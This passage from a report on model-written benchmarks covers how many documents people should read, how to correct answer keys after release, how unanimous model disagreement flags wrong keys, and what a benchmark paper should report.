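Liu, Soni and Nguyen call their audit exploratory because it covers few notes and relies on a single model family. Benchmark developers should not also use their verifier as the auditor, and people should check some of the auditor's decisions.

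### How many documents should people read?

If people read n randomly chosen documents and find no faults, they can rule out fault rates above roughly 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, if 3% of all the documents were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean sample of that size is still compatible with a fault rate of about 3%. To show that fewer than 1% are faulty, people would have to read about 300 documents and find no faults.

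If readers find five faults in 100 documents, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. Finding 20 in 400 also gives a rate of 5%, but narrows the range to about 3% to 8%. Yao and colleagues found 94 of 100 accepted items usable, which is compatible with a fault rate of 2% to 13%. These ranges assume that the readers notice every fault. Developers can test this by adding a few documents with planted faults to the sample without telling the readers which ones.

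The readers' time is better spent on a sample with extra hard documents than on a simple random sample, because most faults are in the hard documents. In the earlier example, 35% of the 2,825 accepted documents are hard, so a random sample of 100 would include about 35 hard ones. If eight of these were faulty, the true rate for hard documents could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. If the sample instead had 70 hard documents and 30 easy ones, and 17 of the hard ones were faulty, the range would narrow to 15% to 36%.

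The developers then have to weight the results, because the share of hard documents is twice as large in the sample as in the benchmark. If all 17 faults are in hard documents, the estimated overall fault rate is 0.35 × 17/70, or about 9%, rather than 17%.

Documents that needed rewrites also need extra checking, because more of them contain difficult facts. If the developers in the example rewrite failed documents, 9% of those accepted on the first attempt are faulty, compared with 18% on the second and 23% on the third. The pipeline should record how many attempts each document took. Reading some rejected drafts would show how often the verifier rejects faithful documents.

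When a question depends on several documents, people should sample questions and read all the documents each one needs, because even a low fault rate per document can lead to many wrong answers in the answer key.

### Correcting the key after release

Correcting a published benchmark can change its results substantially. Sous (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Most of the audited cases first marked wrong were due to marking errors, wrong reference solutions or unclear questions. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on that exam's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Some of the increase may come from dropping flawed questions, since the new score covers only those the physicists kept.

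Revising a benchmark can also change how models rank. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second place after a revision. But if reviewers check only the answers marked wrong, scores can only rise, because nobody finds the wrong answers that a faulty key marked right.

Sun and colleagues plan to keep correcting EnterpriseRAG-Bench because checking one proposed document is much easier than confirming that no other document answers a question. Before release, they ran three search systems, which work by keywords, by similarity of meaning and by browsing files. Because these methods differ, the pooled results include sources that any one system would miss.

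Three model judges then label each document as required, valid (relevant but not necessary) or invalid. The rules favour the existing key. A document already in the key stays unless a majority of judges call it invalid, while a new document is added only if a majority call it required. If any one judge's labels match the existing key, the pipeline keeps the key unchanged. If the list of required documents changes, the pipeline generates a new answer from it.

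These rules keep most correct keys but also some wrong ones. Suppose each judge has a 20% chance of mistakenly siding with a wrong key, independently of the others. At least one of the three will do so with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so about half of the wrong keys would survive. If each judge has the same chance of mistakenly rejecting a correct key, all three will do so only 0.8% of the time, or more often if they tend to make the same mistakes.

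The public leaderboard uses one fixed answer key for each version of the benchmark. Sun and colleagues collect corrections as new systems are tested but apply them only in the next version, so systems on the same leaderboard are scored against the same key.

Corrections can favour the systems that prompt them, even if every correction is right. Suppose two equally good systems each lose 20 of the 500 questions because the key omits valid documents that they found. If only one developer reports these omissions, that system gains four points in the next version and the other gains nothing. Developers also have little reason to report errors that help them. Fixing the key between versions prevents changes in the middle of a comparison, but the next version will still include the imbalance.

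Benchmark maintainers can reduce this problem by reviewing a random sample of questions as well as the reported ones, and by hiding from the judges which system proposed a document. They can also score each system on a key that leaves out the corrections it prompted and see whether its rank changes. To compare two systems directly, Sun and colleagues pool the documents found by either system and score both against the updated key. This removes the advantage within the pair, although a third system could still be at a disadvantage.

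In a facts-first benchmark, auditors often need to correct the document rather than the answer key. If the outage report gives 321 customers and the table gives 312, correcting the report keeps the collection consistent. Changing the key to 321 would fix that question, but an email elsewhere in the collection might still say 312. Systems tested before the report was corrected will need another run.

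### When strong models agree that the key is wrong

Reading every question in a large benchmark takes too much work, so auditors need a way to find the suspicious ones. They can look for questions on which many strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer that differed from the key.

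The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the researchers could not settle the other six. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found 34 of the errors, but 29 were new. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. One question is about how buying a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and output (GDP). According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and output stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

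Unanimous disagreement with the key was thus a very reliable sign of an error, but it missed 60% of the errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and all 12 models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them. The method misses an error if even one model agrees with the key. MMLU has also been public for years, so some models may have memorised its wrong answers. Flagging questions where at least 10 of the 12 models disagree with the key would probably catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

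Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence of correctness on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong according to the answer key, and on the hardest benchmark, MedXpertQA, 79% were. The key may contain some errors, but most of an expert benchmark's key is unlikely to be wrong, so shared mistakes are the more likely explanation.

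Suppose 2% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and all the models agree on the right answer for 40% of those questions. If they also agree on a wrong answer for 0.1% of the questions with a correct key, then the key is wrong for 89% of the questions where they all agree on a different answer. If they agree on a wrong answer for 2% of the correctly keyed questions, that share falls to 29%. The models' votes look the same in both cases, so a person has to check each disagreement before changing the key.

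Gorbett and colleagues found that, at worst, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They also developed a way to detect some of these shared errors without an answer key. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Developers could ask verifiers whether the outage report gives 04:05 as the only end time, then ask the same about 04:30. The method misses errors where both models accept only the false claim, because neither model contradicts itself. Contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the errors that models shared in their written verdicts, depending on the dataset.

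Models can also miss the same things because they share instructions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search company filings for certain limits in loan agreements. About one in twenty of the filings that all four marked as having no such limit had one. Gun traced all 16 of the sampled misses to rules that the models had in common, such as which part of the filing they read. Several verifiers with the same prompt and excerpt may therefore miss the same fault, however different the models are. Changing the prompt or the form of the question for one of them is an easy precaution.

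The models' answers can match the answer key even when both are wrong. If both are based on the same misreading of "next Friday", as in the earlier example, there is no disagreement to investigate.

The method also tends to overlook the errors that affect rankings. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models all missed 107 medical questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. But a question that every model misses lowers all their scores equally, so close comparisons depend on questions that only some models miss. Claude also doubted the key for 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 doubtful questions left the ranking unchanged. This is reassuring, but another model decided which questions were doubtful, and it may share the tested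 models' mistakes.

An auditor can look for errors in a facts-first benchmark by giving several strong models only the documents that a question needs. If they all answer 321 customers and the answer key has a different number, the generator probably changed the number when it wrote the documents. If they all reply that the documents do not give a number, the generator probably left the fact out. If their answers differ, the wording may be ambiguous, or the question may be hard.

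### What a benchmark paper should report

To let readers judge how far to trust the scores, a paper on a model-written benchmark should report:

- the exact version of the model used as generator, verifier and judge, with the prompts
- how many drafts the verifier rejected and how many rewrites the accepted documents needed, separately for easy and hard items
- the verifier's false-accept rate for each type of planted fault, and its false-reject rate on faithful documents
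- how many items people checked, how they chose them and how many were faulty
- scores without the documents and with only the evidence removed, for each type of question
- scores and rankings when a second generator writes the documents and when a second verifier decides which to keep.
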